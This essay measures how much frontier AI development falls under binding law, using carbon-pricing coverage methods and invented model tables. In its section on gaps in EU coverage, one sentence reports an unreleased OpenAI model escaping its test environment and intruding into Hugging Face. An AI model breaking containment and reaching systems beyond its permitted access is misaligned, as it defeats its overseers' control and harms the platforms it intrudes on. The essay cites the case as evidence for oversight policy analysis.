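# Measuring how much frontier AI development falls under binding oversight

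## What it means to measure the reach of AI oversight

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write, program, reason and work with images. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require companies building such models to, among other things, assess the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The laws differ in which models and companies they cover, and much of the world has no comparable law. This raises the question of how much frontier AI development falls under *binding oversight*, meaning legal duties that an authority can enforce. A natural way to answer is with a *coverage share*, which is the part of an activity that falls under a rule divided by the whole of that activity.

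The share of frontier AI development under binding oversight is easy to calculate once both parts of the fraction are defined, but defining them is difficult, beginning with the word "frontier". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions in use, none of them generally agreed on. Some define the frontier relative to existing models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. Such a definition keeps up with the technology, but a company cannot use it to tell, before training a model, whether a law will apply. Legislators have mostly preferred a fixed threshold of computation. The EU's AI Act does not use the word "frontier". Its strictest tier is for "general-purpose AI models with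 systemic risk", and a model is presumed to belong in that tier once its training passes a set number of operations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the companies' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means in practice.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how one is developed. Developers first collect and clean data. In *pretraining*, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting *base model* contains a broad range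 of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

The next stage is post-training. One of its main forms is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones, for instance according to whether the code it writes works. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. The developer then combines the model with a chat window, filters and access to the web, and deploys the result. Deployment can be internal, for the company's own staff and research, or external, for customers. *Release* means giving others access to the model, either through an interface that the company runs or as an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download.

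Much frontier AI development never leads to a release. Researchers run experiments, drop some models and keep others in-house. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that 40% of the world's AI computing in 2025 and 2026 would go into training models for public release. The rest would go to other uses, including research experiments and *inference*, the running of models after training. For 2027 and 2028 they lowered the share for training public models to 30%. They took these figures from someone else's forecast, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Better figures are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report* describes public knowledge of how companies develop advanced models as limited, especially for systems that stay inside the company.

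### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, reaching the EU law's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. When the EU's law was new, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions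 of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models in that class.

Heim and Koessler justify counting training operations as a proxy for what a model can do by pointing to *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Lower error usually goes with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Compute also has practical advantages. A company can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability tests require a model to test. The calculation costs little, and a provider of computing power could confirm the figure without learning trade secrets. Because training costs rise with compute, a high threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look, with later evaluation guiding the choice of safeguards.

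Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability since Heim and Koessler wrote, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. They expected this to happen gradually. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

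Measuring reach also requires deciding which operations to count. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pretraining, partly because later training then usually added only about 1% to the total. But the *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use (inference), so that reason looks dated. The EU and California both count later training but not inference.

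### The coverage share and the decisions behind it

In symbols, let *A* be the set of all items of the activity, *R* the items in *A* that fall under the rule, and *q* the size of each item:

$$\text{coverage share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} q_i}{\sum_{i \in A} q_i}$$

If the items are models and each counts as one, this is the proportion of models under the rule. If *q* is training compute, large models weigh more. Kumar and Manning estimate that GPT-3 took 46% of the training compute used for all the notable models released in 2020 that the research group Epoch AI tracks. A rule that reached only GPT-3 would have covered one model among many but nearly half the compute. If the activity were all AI computing, and training for release made up 40% of it, as Kumar and Manning assume for 2025, the same rule would have reached about 18%. Because the figure for the same rule can vary this much, anyone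 who reports a coverage share has to say what activity it is a share of.

Measuring oversight also requires checking which activities a rule covers. Under the EU's law, duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and the legal definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before then. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that this leaves a structural gap. It cites an OpenAI model that, while still unreleased, broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026 and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the regimes that use compute thresholds and found none that attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a trained model. The share of released models covered by rules may therefore be high even when most of what companies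 do with their chips is not covered.

The share also depends on which rules count. Including companies' voluntary promises would raise it, but a company can drop a promise. Laws differ in whether their duties attach to each model or to the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has argued for regulating large developers as businesses, following the pattern of financial regulation, and such a rule could cover a company's experiments and internal models as well as its products. A law may also name a model in its definitions without imposing much on it, and a company may have real duties that no official has ever checked, so legal definitions, substantive duties and official checks need separate shares.

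The share of frontier AI development under binding oversight can change from one day to the next as rules take effect or become enforceable. The EU's duties for the largest models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A measure for July 2026 would therefore include the EU's rules if it counted all legal duties, but not if it counted only enforceable ones. Each new model also changes the total against which the share is measured.

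It is hard to assign a model to one territory, since a company may train it in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It does not cover a model that a Chinese company trains and offers only in China. Companies can also keep a product out of a market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* collected 68 delayed or withheld releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, with data protection law the main barrier. The share of models on sale in Europe that the law covers can therefore differ widely from the share it covers worldwide, and the European figure leaves out withheld models.

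### Who would use the figure

The most obvious user of such a measure is a legislator choosing a threshold. Anthropic backed 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, a change that McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. A regulator can use their forecast to estimate roughly how many models it might have to supervise. A coverage share would show how much more of the frontier the lower threshold brings in for the extra work. California still has choices like this to make. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the state's law should apply to among the open questions about putting it into practice.

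States negotiating a joint limit would want to know what share of frontier development the signatories control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules tied to compute, alongside international institutions modeled on those for nuclear technology. It favors compute partly because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. If that holds, a handful of governments could cover most of the frontier, though their treaty would cover less of it if cheaper training allowed more companies to take part. The fraction would show this decline as long as its denominator included the new companies.

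To judge whether rules are keeping up, it is more useful to track how the share of frontier development under binding oversight changes than to measure it in any one year. If the threshold stays fixed while algorithms improve, the number of models above it can rise while the proportion of highly capable models above it falls. Someone who tracked only the number would conclude that oversight was expanding.

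### What carbon pricing can and cannot lend

Carbon pricing is a useful model because economists have faced much the same problem there for years. Carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes form a patchwork of national and regional laws, each with its own sectors and exemptions, and production can move to places without a price. The climate responds to total global emissions, so local cuts may achieve little if emissions rise elsewhere. Economists have developed methods for stating coverage as a share of world emissions, allowing for unequal prices and estimating how much activity shifts abroad. These methods carry over in outline to frontier AI, where the laws are a similar patchwork and activity is at least partly mobile. The units do not, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same quantity in any country and any year, while 10^25 FLOP yields more capability as algorithms improve. Governments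 also compile inventories of emissions, which provide a denominator for measuring coverage. For AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the compute rules it examines rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking that the figures are right or that companies have disclosed every relevant run.

As of December 2026, no government or international body appears to publish the share of frontier AI development that falls under binding oversight. Official work has focused on classification. For example, the EU's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated six expert reports on how to sort models into legal categories. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the provision). That list could supply part of the numerator for such a share, but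 not the denominator. The closest unofficial measure, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores 21 legal and policy instruments on 29 kinds of risk, with an average of 0.64 out of 3. The scores measure which risks the instruments address, not how much AI development the instruments cover.

Even simple counts of large models differ. Rijo reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Epoch AI's data for May 2026 and gives a count of about 18. A running total should not shrink, so the two counts presumably use different criteria for inclusion. CSIS refers to notable models currently on the market.

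A real inventory would have to come from inside the companies. Anthropic has made a start with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that each company log all its chip-hours by type of work in a database open to audit. They think their basic method would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown in AI development depended on it, but that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

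## How the share of emissions under a carbon price is measured

Carbon pricing already has the kind of full inventory that Dean and Larsen propose for AI companies' computing. Governments put a direct price on emissions in two main ways. A *carbon tax* charges a set amount for each tonne emitted. In an *emissions trading system* (ETS), companies must hand over a permit, called an allowance, for each tonne they emit. Companies can trade allowances, so the market sets the price. Under both policies, governments often measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) equivalent, which expresses methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

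The World Bank publishes the best-known measure of how far carbon pricing reaches every spring. Its *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 policies, seven more than a year earlier, covering just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, and governments collected more than $107 billion in 2025. Most of the growth in coverage has come from trading systems, which covered 8% of global emissions in 2016 and around 26% in 2026, while carbon taxes stayed at about 4 to 5%, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets*, a summary of the Bank's annual report.

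### From a list of laws to a percentage

The calculation starts with a list of implemented policies. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* counts a policy as implemented once it has a basis in legislation and companies face obligations that are "in force and enforced". Brazil and Türkiye are still developing their trading systems, so those systems are not included in the 29%. If all the systems at that stage took effect, the share would rise to around one-third.

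A law typically names industries or fuels, so the next step is to work out which emissions it covers. The most detailed public record for this purpose is the World Carbon Pricing Database, compiled by the economist Geoffroy Dolphin, which goes back to 1990. It sorts each country's emissions into the source categories governments use in reports to the United Nations, and divides emissions from burning fuel further into coal, oil and natural gas. For each combination, it records whether a tax or trading system applies and at what price. In France, for example, the national carbon tax applies to road transport, among other things, while the EU's trading system covers power stations and industry, so a list of French laws alone would miss much of the country's carbon pricing (Dolphin, *World Carbon Pricing Database*, 2022).

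Dolphin and Merkle (2024), in *Emissions-weighted carbon price*, then attach a quantity of emissions to each category. For countries, they take most of the data from the International Energy Agency and from EDGAR, an emissions database that the European Commission maintains. They also allow for exemptions within a category. The EU's trading system, for example, leaves out plants below 20 megawatts. Dolphin and Merkle handle such cases with a *coverage factor*, the fraction of a category's emissions that the policy really reaches. For sector *k*, fuel *j* and policy *m*, the share of a country's emissions under the policy is

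$$s_{k,j,m} = \frac{I_{k,j,m} \times e_{k,j} \times cf_{k,m}}{E}$$

where *I* is 1 if the policy applies and 0 if it does not, *e* is the emissions from that fuel in that sector, *cf* is the coverage factor and *E* is the country's total emissions. Adding up these shares would count some emissions twice, because a tax and a trading system can apply to the same tonne. The last step is therefore to subtract the overlap, *ω*:

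$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{k,j} \Big( \sum_{m} s_{k,j,m} - \omega_{k,j} \Big)$$

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year: 40 million from coal power, 20 million from gas in industry, 25 million from road fuel and 15 million from farming. A trading system covers power and industry but exempts small plants, which produce a tenth of the emissions in each sector, so it covers 36 + 18 = 54 million tonnes. A carbon tax covers road fuel and industrial gas, or 45 million tonnes. The two add up to 99 million, but 18 million tonnes of industrial emissions are counted in both, so the correct coverage is 81%. Similarly, an AI model that falls under both the EU's law and California's should be counted only once.

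The choice of which countries' emissions to include in the total can change the measured share as much as the laws do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) measures the share for 79 countries. Its *Carbon pricing mechanisms are evolving* (2025) reports that carbon taxes and trading systems covered almost 27% of these countries' emissions in 2023, up from 15% in 2018. Its *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025) estimates that China's extension of its trading system to aluminium, cement and steel could raise the share to 34% in 2025. The key messages reproduced beside the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) give only about 28% of global emissions for that year. The OECD's 79 countries produce about 82% of global emissions, and 34% of 82% is 28%, so the two figures agree if the other countries price almost none of their emissions.

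The measured share also depends on which gases are counted. In the 79 countries the OECD covers, CO2 from energy use makes up about 74% of greenhouse gas emissions. Taxes and trading systems reach only 3 or 4% of the rest, which includes methane from farming. If the OECD had counted only CO2 from energy use, its 2023 figure would have been roughly 35% instead of 27%.

The World Bank's figure is harder to compare with the World Carbon Pricing Database because the two cover different gases. The World Bank counts all greenhouse gases, while Dolphin and Merkle have so far calculated coverage only for CO2, partly because many countries lack detailed inventories of other gases. Spain's tax on fluorinated gases, which covers about 2% of the country's emissions, is therefore on the World Bank's list but not in the CO2 figures. The World Bank also estimates coverage separately for each policy, using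 official sources where it can. According to the methods page of its *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing Dashboard*, these estimates do not necessarily account for all exemptions and size thresholds.

*How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) uses an updated version of Dolphin and Merkle's data and reports that 7% of the world's CO2 emissions carried a price in 2010 and 30% in 2025. The World Bank's figure for all greenhouse gases in 2026 is 29%, but the two figures are probably close partly by coincidence. Counting only CO2 should give a higher share for the same set of laws, but Dolphin and Merkle's data treat exemptions more strictly, which lowers the share, and the World Bank's figure includes new systems that started in 2026.

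### Weighting coverage by price

A coverage share treats a tonne that costs its emitter $1 in the same way as a tonne that costs $100. Dolphin and Merkle's *emissions-weighted carbon price* takes the difference into account. It is the average price over all of an economy's emissions, with unpriced emissions counted at zero:

$$\text{weighted price} = \sum_{i} p_i \times s_i$$

Here *p* is the price on a group of emissions and *s* is that group's share of the total. If 40% of emissions are priced at $50 a tonne, 30% are priced at $20 and 30% are unpriced, coverage is 70% and the weighted price is 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = $26. If all covered emissions were priced at $1, coverage would still be 70%, but the weighted price would be $0.70. The table adds a third economy, with a high price on a small share of emissions.

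| Prices in the economy | Coverage | Weighted price | Average price on covered emissions | Share priced above $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% at $50, 30% at $20, 30% unpriced | 70% | $26 | $37 | 40% |
| 70% at $1, 30% unpriced | 70% | $0.70 | $1 | 0% |
| 26% at $100, 74% unpriced | 26% | $26 | $100 | 26% |

The economies in the top and bottom rows have the same weighted price, although one's policy covers 70% of emissions and the other's only 26%. A weighted price is therefore a poor substitute for a coverage share, and it makes sense to publish both. The same would be true of an AI measure that weighted each model by the strictness of its legal duties.

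"Average carbon price" can refer to either of the two price columns. Our World in Data's *Carbon price vs. share of global CO₂ emissions covered* averages over priced emissions only, dividing Dolphin and Merkle's weighted price by the coverage share. In the first economy, this changes the average from $26 to $37. The World Bank's $21 also appears to be an average over priced emissions. If so, the average over all the world's emissions is about $6 a tonne (29% of $21).

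Where a tax and a trading system apply to the same emissions, the database adds the two prices, as Dolphin explains in *Emissions-weighted Carbon Price*, the notes to the data. In 2026, for example, British power stations faced an allowance price of about $55 a tonne and a separate tax of about $24, for a combined price of about $79. A coverage share counts these emissions only once, but the weighted price includes both policies because the second makes emitting more expensive even though it covers no additional emissions.

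Ritchie and Rosado used the database to rank the world's carbon prices. Less than 0.5% of global CO2 emissions are priced above $100 a tonne, in a few countries such as Uruguay, Sweden and Norway. About another 5%, mostly in the EU's trading system, are priced between $65 and $90. Most other priced emissions cost less than $10 a tonne, and some barely $1. China's trading system covers about 15% of global CO2 emissions, half of all priced emissions, at around $10 a tonne. The price level matters for behaviour. Ritchie and Rosado calculate that a carbon price of $5 a tonne adds less than 1% to the cost of petrol, while $100 adds around 15%. They note that median estimates of the damage from a tonne of CO2 tend to exceed $100.

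A carbon price that cuts emissions can also lower both measured coverage and the weighted average price, because both are calculated from current emissions. Suppose 40 million of a country's 100 million tonnes carry a price of $50, and those priced emissions then halve while the rest stay the same. The law has not changed, but coverage falls from 40% to 25% (20 out of 80) and the weighted price from $20 to $12.50. The result would be the same if the factories had moved abroad, a form of carbon leakage, instead of becoming cleaner. Dolphin and Merkle's published series uses each year's own emissions where possible, so it mixes changes in law with changes in the economy. They point out that one can instead hold the emissions shares fixed at a reference year. Both figures in the example would then stay the same, which is correct for tracking what legislators did but misleading as a measure of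 how much of today's emissions carries a price.

### Benchmark shares and effective carbon rates

Another way to keep very low prices from counting in full is to set a benchmark and count only the emissions priced above it. With a benchmark of $30, the first economy in the table scores 40% and the second scores zero. The World Bank's dashboard shows that just 1% of global emissions are priced above the level the Bank recommends. This measure is easy to explain, but a small price rise can change the score more than a large one. Under a $30 benchmark, a country that raises its price from $2 to $29 still scores zero, while a rise from $29 to $31 brings all the emissions covered by that price into the count.

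The OECD avoids some of this problem by applying several benchmarks to its *effective carbon rate*, the sum of the carbon tax, the allowance price and any excise tax on fuel, in euros per tonne of CO2. Excise tax on petrol is usually charged per litre, which is easy to convert because a litre of petrol releases a known amount of CO2. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates in 2023* (2025) finds that 44% of emissions in its 79 countries had an effective rate above zero. Carbon taxes and trading systems covered almost 27% of emissions and excise taxes covered 24%, so roughly 7% must have fallen under both.

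About 16% of emissions had a rate above €30 a tonne in 2023, compared with 13% in 2018. The share at €60 or more rose from 7% to about 11% over the same period, and the share at €120 or more from 3% to 4%. These shares grew more slowly than coverage by taxes and trading systems, which nearly doubled.

The OECD finds that 4% of emissions are priced above €120 per tonne of CO2, while Ritchie and Rosado find that less than 0.5% are priced above $100. Most of the difference comes from fuel taxes, which Ritchie and Rosado leave out. Where excise taxes apply to road transport, they average €97 per tonne, and only 6% of emissions in that sector have an effective rate of zero, compared with 71% in industry. In many countries, fuel excise taxes are far older than climate policy, and governments have relied on them to raise money. Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the measure. They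 belong in a measure of incentives, because a driver has the same reason to burn less petrol whatever the tax is called, but they make less sense in a measure of how much governments have done about climate change. Data protection law raises a similar question for AI, since legislators did not write it with frontier models in mind but it still delays their release.

### What the figures leave out

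The World Bank counts emissions as covered if obligations are in force, even if the price is zero. This is a weaker test than the price above zero that is often used to describe coverage. Japan's new trading system covers 60% of the country's emissions and had a price of $0 on the dashboard in 2026. Mexico's covers 36%, also at $0. Poland's carbon tax applies to 24% of the country's emissions, but the rate is so low that it rounds to zero dollars a tonne, and it raised only $7 million in 2025. Indonesia's trading system covers 21% of emissions at about $1. These systems still have some value, because many of the companies in them have to monitor and report their emissions, and a government can raise the price later once a system exists. But a rise in coverage may mean only that more companies have joined a system, even if none of them has a reason to emit less.

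#### Free allowances

Even where the market price is high, companies may not pay it on most of their emissions, because governments give many allowances away for free. This eases the transition for heavy industry and protects companies from foreign competitors that pay no carbon price. Dividing revenue by covered emissions gives a rough idea of the scale of this practice. The World Bank's 29% corresponds to 15.6 billion tonnes, so revenue of $107 billion is just under $7 per covered tonne, a third of the average price of nearly $21. Free allowances probably explain much of the gap, although the comparison is imperfect because the revenue is for 2025 and the coverage for 2026, and the newest systems had not yet had time to raise any money.

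Free allowances reduce a company's *average* carbon price, which is its total carbon bill divided by its emissions, but generally leave its *marginal* price, the price of one more tonne, intact. The lower figure is therefore not simply the true price. A steelmaker that receives free allowances for all its emissions can sell any it does not use, so cutting a tonne earns it the full market price. If it emits an extra tonne, it has to buy an allowance at that price. The average price matters for larger decisions, such as whether to build a new low-carbon plant or keep an old one running.

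The OECD calculates both the market price of an allowance and the average price companies pay per tonne after free allowances. In the EU's trading system in 2023, an allowance cost €83.60 on average, but industry received 77.7% of its allowances free, so it paid an average of €18.65 for each tonne the system covered. Power companies received almost none free and paid €81.65. In China, the market price for power companies was €8.34, but they received all their allowances free, so their average price was zero. Across all 79 countries, accounting for free allowances lowers the effective carbon rate from €9 to €5 a tonne in electricity and from €8 to €3 in industry. Neither price affects the coverage share, which counts a tonne from a Chinese power station the same as a tonne from a European one.

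#### India's intensity-based system

India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme, launched in 2026, gives each company a target for emissions per unit of output, whereas many trading systems cap total emissions. Companies that beat their target receive certificates, which they can sell to companies that miss theirs. Down To Earth reports that the scheme covers around 490 industrial sites and companies in seven sectors, with emissions of about 477 million tonnes. Only the systems in China, the EU and South Korea cover more emissions.

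For example, suppose a cement plant has a target of 0.60 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement but emits 0.65. If it makes a million tonnes of cement, it emits 650,000 tonnes of CO2 and must buy certificates for the 50,000 tonnes above its target. At $10 each, the certificates cost $500,000, or about 77 cents per tonne emitted. The plant still saves $10 for every tonne it avoids through cleaner production, but it has little reason to make less cement. If a cleaner plant that emits 0.55 tonnes per tonne of cement doubled its output, its emissions would double and it would receive twice as many certificates.

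The World Bank counts all 477 million tonnes under India's scheme as covered, although the dashboard doesn't list a price for it yet. *Getting price signal right early* (2026), a June announcement from the energy finance institute IEEFA, still describes a price as yet to form. The scheme covers about 0.9% of global emissions. If other gains and losses roughly cancelled out, it accounts for most of the rise in the World Bank's figure from about 28% in 2025 to just over 29% in 2026. The previous year's rise was larger, from 24% to 28%, according to S&P Global's *Global carbon pricing coverage hits 28% as compliance demand triples* (2025).

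#### Fuel subsidies

A government can tax carbon with one law and subsidise fuel with another, but standard coverage figures include only the tax. *Measuring Total Carbon Pricing* (Agnolucci, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a *total carbon price* that adds fuel taxes to direct carbon prices and subtracts subsidies. In the first economy in the table, a subsidy worth $30 a tonne on the 30% of emissions without a carbon price would lower the net weighted price from $26 to $17 but leave coverage at 70%.

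Working out taxes and subsidies from each country's laws takes a lot of work, and many developing countries do not publish enough information. Agnolucci and colleagues therefore compare the retail price of a fuel with what it costs to supply, and infer a tax if the price is higher or a subsidy if it is lower. This is less accurate where price data are poor, but it allowed them to cover 142 countries from 1991 to 2021. They found that direct carbon pricing had grown to cover roughly a quarter of global emissions, yet the global total carbon price was not much higher than in 1994. Fuel taxes still made up most of that total price, and they had stagnated.

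Several of Agnolucci and colleagues' cases show how a new carbon tax can change the statistics more than it changes incentives. When Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991, it also cut other fuel taxes. Uruguay lowered its existing gasoline tax when it introduced a carbon tax in 2022, a change that Agnolucci and colleagues regard as neutral. Yet Uruguay's carbon tax, at $166 a tonne, is now among the highest on the World Bank's dashboard. Mexico, by contrast, phased out gasoline and diesel subsidies and introduced fuel taxes as well as a carbon tax, so a measure of direct carbon prices alone would understate the change. Indonesia announced plans for a carbon tax in 2022, the same year its parliament approved an increase in energy subsidies. Subsidies for fossil fuel consumption doubled worldwide that year, but the total carbon price series doesn't capture the increase because it ends in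 2021.

#### Repeal

Governments can also repeal carbon prices. Canada's federal fuel charge ran from 2019 to 2025, and the World Bank's dashboard now lists it as abolished, along with British Columbia's carbon tax, which dated from 2008. Canada has kept carbon pricing for industry, at 95 Canadian dollars a tonne. Despite the loss of the fuel charge, the global coverage figure rose between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the World Bank's report because other countries had added systems.

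A global total records only the net change, so it can stay level or rise while one country repeals a substantial tax and another starts a system without a price. That exchange would lower a weighted price. Neither measure shows how long the remaining policies will last. Down To Earth reports that Ireland postponed a scheduled increase in its carbon tax in response to rising fuel costs. Irish coverage did not change, but companies that had planned for the higher rate learned that the schedule was less firm than it looked. The expected future price may matter more than the current one for decisions about a plant that will run for 30 years, but coverage shares do not include it.

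#### Old and revised emissions data

Researchers know which laws are in force in a given year years before they have that year's emissions data. For most countries, Dolphin and Merkle had inventories only up to 2020, so their coverage figures for 2021 and 2022 combine each year's laws with emissions from 2020. The OECD's figures for 2023 use energy-related CO2 emissions from 2023 for its members and other large economies, and from 2021 for most other countries. Its data on other gases are from 2022.

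Coverage figures from different editions of the OECD's report are also hard to compare. The OECD warns that figures for the same year can differ between editions because the underlying emissions estimates have changed. It has also changed the denominator, from CO2 from energy use in the 2023 report to all greenhouse gases in the 2025 edition. To show a real trend, the OECD recalculated its 2018 and 2021 figures for the same 71 countries. The share of emissions covered by trading systems rose from 10.1% in 2018 to 20.1% in 2021 and 21.6% in 2023, with most of the growth coming between 2018 and 2021.

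For carbon, these delays cause only small errors because global emissions change slowly. If emissions outside the pricing systems grew by 5% after the last inventory while covered emissions stayed flat, the true share would be 28% instead of the reported 29%. The computing power used for frontier AI can multiply over the same two or three years, so a coverage share calculated from an equally old total could be wrong by a large factor.

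## What to count as frontier AI development

Economists who measure carbon pricing count tonnes of emissions, but frontier AI development has no agreed unit. It would be reasonable to count models, training runs, computing time or companies.

### One rule and five invented models

Suppose three companies do all the world's frontier AI development. The companies, models and figures in this example are invented. Each compute figure covers a model's *final training run*, which includes the pretraining and post-training that produce the finished model but not earlier experiments.

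| Model | Developer | Final-run compute (10^26 FLOP) | Availability | Under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 3.0 | Released | Yes |
| A2 | A | 0.8 | Released | No |
| A3 | A | 6.0 | Internal only | No |
| B1 | B | 2.0 | Released | Yes |
| C1 | C (foreign) | 0.2 | Released, open-weight | No |

The rule applies to released models with a final run above 1.0 units, so it covers A1 and B1. The five final runs add up to 12.0 units. If final runs make up a quarter of the companies' research compute, the total, including experiments, is 48 units.

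| What is counted | Total | Under the rule | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Released models | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Developers with at least one covered model | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Compute of all final runs | 12.0 | 5.0 | 42% |
| Compute of released models' final runs | 6.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| All research compute | 48 | 5.0 | 10% |

The law covers 83% of the compute behind released models but misses 90% of the research, so a minister and an opponent could truthfully give parliament very different accounts of its coverage.

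### Counting models or developers

Counting models is the easiest method, because companies announce their releases and nobody has to estimate the compute each model took. But it gives every model the same weight, so C1 counts as much as A3, which took 30 times the compute.

It is also unclear what counts as one model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash four times, for versions from April, May, June and September 2025. If company A released three minor updates to A1 and each counted as a new model, the rule's coverage would rise from 40% to 63% (five models out of eight). Measuring coverage by compute is less sensitive to this problem, because an update usually takes little extra training and an analyst can count the compute of the shared base model once.

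Developers are easier to tell apart than models, and there are few of them. But a rule can apply to one of a company's models and not to the rest of its work. Company A counts as covered because of A1, even though the rule does not apply to A3, its largest model. If a developer counted as covered only when all its models were, only company B would qualify, and the share of developers covered would fall from 67% to 33%.

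A count of developers makes more sense for a developer-based rule, which places duties on the company. If such a rule applied to all research at A and B, it would cover about 98% of research compute in the example, assuming that final runs are a quarter of the total at each company. The share of developers covered would still be 67%, because company C counts as much as company A despite doing about 2% of the research.

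### Weighting models by capability

Governments regulate frontier models mainly because of what the models can do, which is a reason to weight each model by its capability. Weighting by training compute can give more weight to a less capable model. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more for each whole-numbered generation. GPT-5 still scores higher on the Capabilities Index, at 150 compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

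Capability scores cannot be added together the way tonnes or operations can. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on the index, and LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023, scores 91. Using these scores directly as weights would make LLaMA-7B worth 59% of Gemini 3 Pro. Subtracting 90 from every score would leave the gaps between models unchanged but make LLaMA-7B worth only 2%. The index, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero, so it gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

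In the five-model example, suppose that A1 scores 160, A2 158, A3 170, B1 155 and C1 152. The rule covers 40% of capability if models are weighted by these scores and 33% if they are weighted by points above 150. The second figure is lower partly because A2 is more capable than B1 but used too little compute to fall under the rule.

One could count the models within a set distance of the leader instead of adding up scores. In a version of the index that runs to December 2025, seven models are within five points of Gemini 3 Pro, all from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty are within ten points, including five from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Whether China has any frontier models therefore depends on the distance chosen. The scores are too imprecise to settle the question, since the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone spans about seven points.

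Outsiders can usually test only models they have access to, so the index consists of released models, with a few exceptions such as Google's PaLM from 2022. A company can measure *pretraining loss*, the model's error in predicting text, without waiting for post-training. But as Kaplan points out, this loss does not reflect what the model later learns through reinforcement learning.

### Final runs and the research behind them

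The compute used in final training runs is easy to add up and matches how legislators have written their thresholds, but it is only a small share of the compute companies use.

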